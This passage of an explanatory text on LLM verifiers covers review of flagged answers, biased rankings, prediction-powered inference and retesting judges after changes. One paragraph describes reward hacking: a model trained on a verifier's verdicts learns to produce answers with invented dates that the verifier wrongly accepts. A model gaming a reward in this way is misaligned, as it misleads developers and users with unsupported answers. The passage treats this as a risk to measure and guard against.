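When a verifier blocks answers, each false rejection withholds a good answer. In the example with 50 unsupported answers in 1,000, blocking would stop 35 unsupported answers but also withhold 48 good ones. That trade-off might be acceptable for advice about medicine doses but not for opening hours. The cost-based threshold described earlier can set this balance.

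False rejections do much less harm when a person reviews the flagged answers. At five minutes per answer, a reviewer would need about seven hours for the 83 flagged answers and would find one real error every 12 minutes, compared with one every 100 minutes when reading answers at random. A verifier can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms, although many false alarms may make reviewers careless. Reviewers should also read some accepted answers, because otherwise nobody will find any of the 15 errors that the verifier missed.

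When a verifier is used to rank models, it matters more that its error rates are the same for every model than that they are low. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* compared GPT-5.2's preferences with people's on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found that they matched on 68%. If the errors were symmetrical and the same for every model, a chatbot that people preferred 60% of the time would win about 54% of GPT-5.2's comparisons. The gaps between chatbots would shrink, but their order would stay the same. Errors that favour one model can reverse the order, as in the biology example.

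A few human labels can help with rankings too. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), PPI with labels for 5% of the items gave rankings that correlated with the true ones at 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.79 on another, though the intervals were wide, from about 0.45 to 0.9. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods like PPI assume the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results. A leaderboard breaks this assumption if it keeps collecting extra votes on pairs of models with close results.

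False acceptances are most dangerous when the verdict serves as a training reward, because training makes a model produce more of whatever is rewarded. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer with a certain kind of invented date but wrongly rejects 5% of supported answers. Answers with those invented dates then receive a higher average reward than supported answers. As the model learns to produce them, the false acceptance rate rises above the one measured before training. A developer would need to label new answers throughout training and use a separate verifier, or people, to measure the final result. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from many carries a similar risk, since it favours answers the verifier overrates.

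### When to test again

Usami and colleagues treat a judge as the combination of a model version, chat template, grading instructions, decoding settings, parser and serving software, so changing any of these makes a new judge that needs its own test. The July 2026 audit of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, described earlier, also found that biases differed between versions of the same model.

Testing a new verifier takes little extra work, because it can be run on answers that people have already labelled. But if those labels are used to choose the best of many verifiers, fresh labels are needed to measure the winner's performance, as they are when choosing among sets of examples. New labels are also needed when the answering model, the documents or the kinds of questions change, since the old answers no longer represent those the verifier will check.

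The model behind a verifier can change without notice. NAAIMES warns that a provider may alter how it serves a model, for instance by compressing it. Rerunning the verifier on the same labelled answers every month or so would reveal a large change of this kind.

A jump in the acceptance rate is another reason to test the verifier. If the rate rises from 82% to 88%, the share of supported answers may have risen from 80% to 89%. Or that share may have stayed at 80% while the verifier went from catching 70% of unsupported answers to catching only 40%. Rerunning the verifier on the old labelled answers will reveal whether the verifier itself has changed. But if it is missing more because the answering model has started to make subtler errors, detecting this requires labelling some of the model's new answers.
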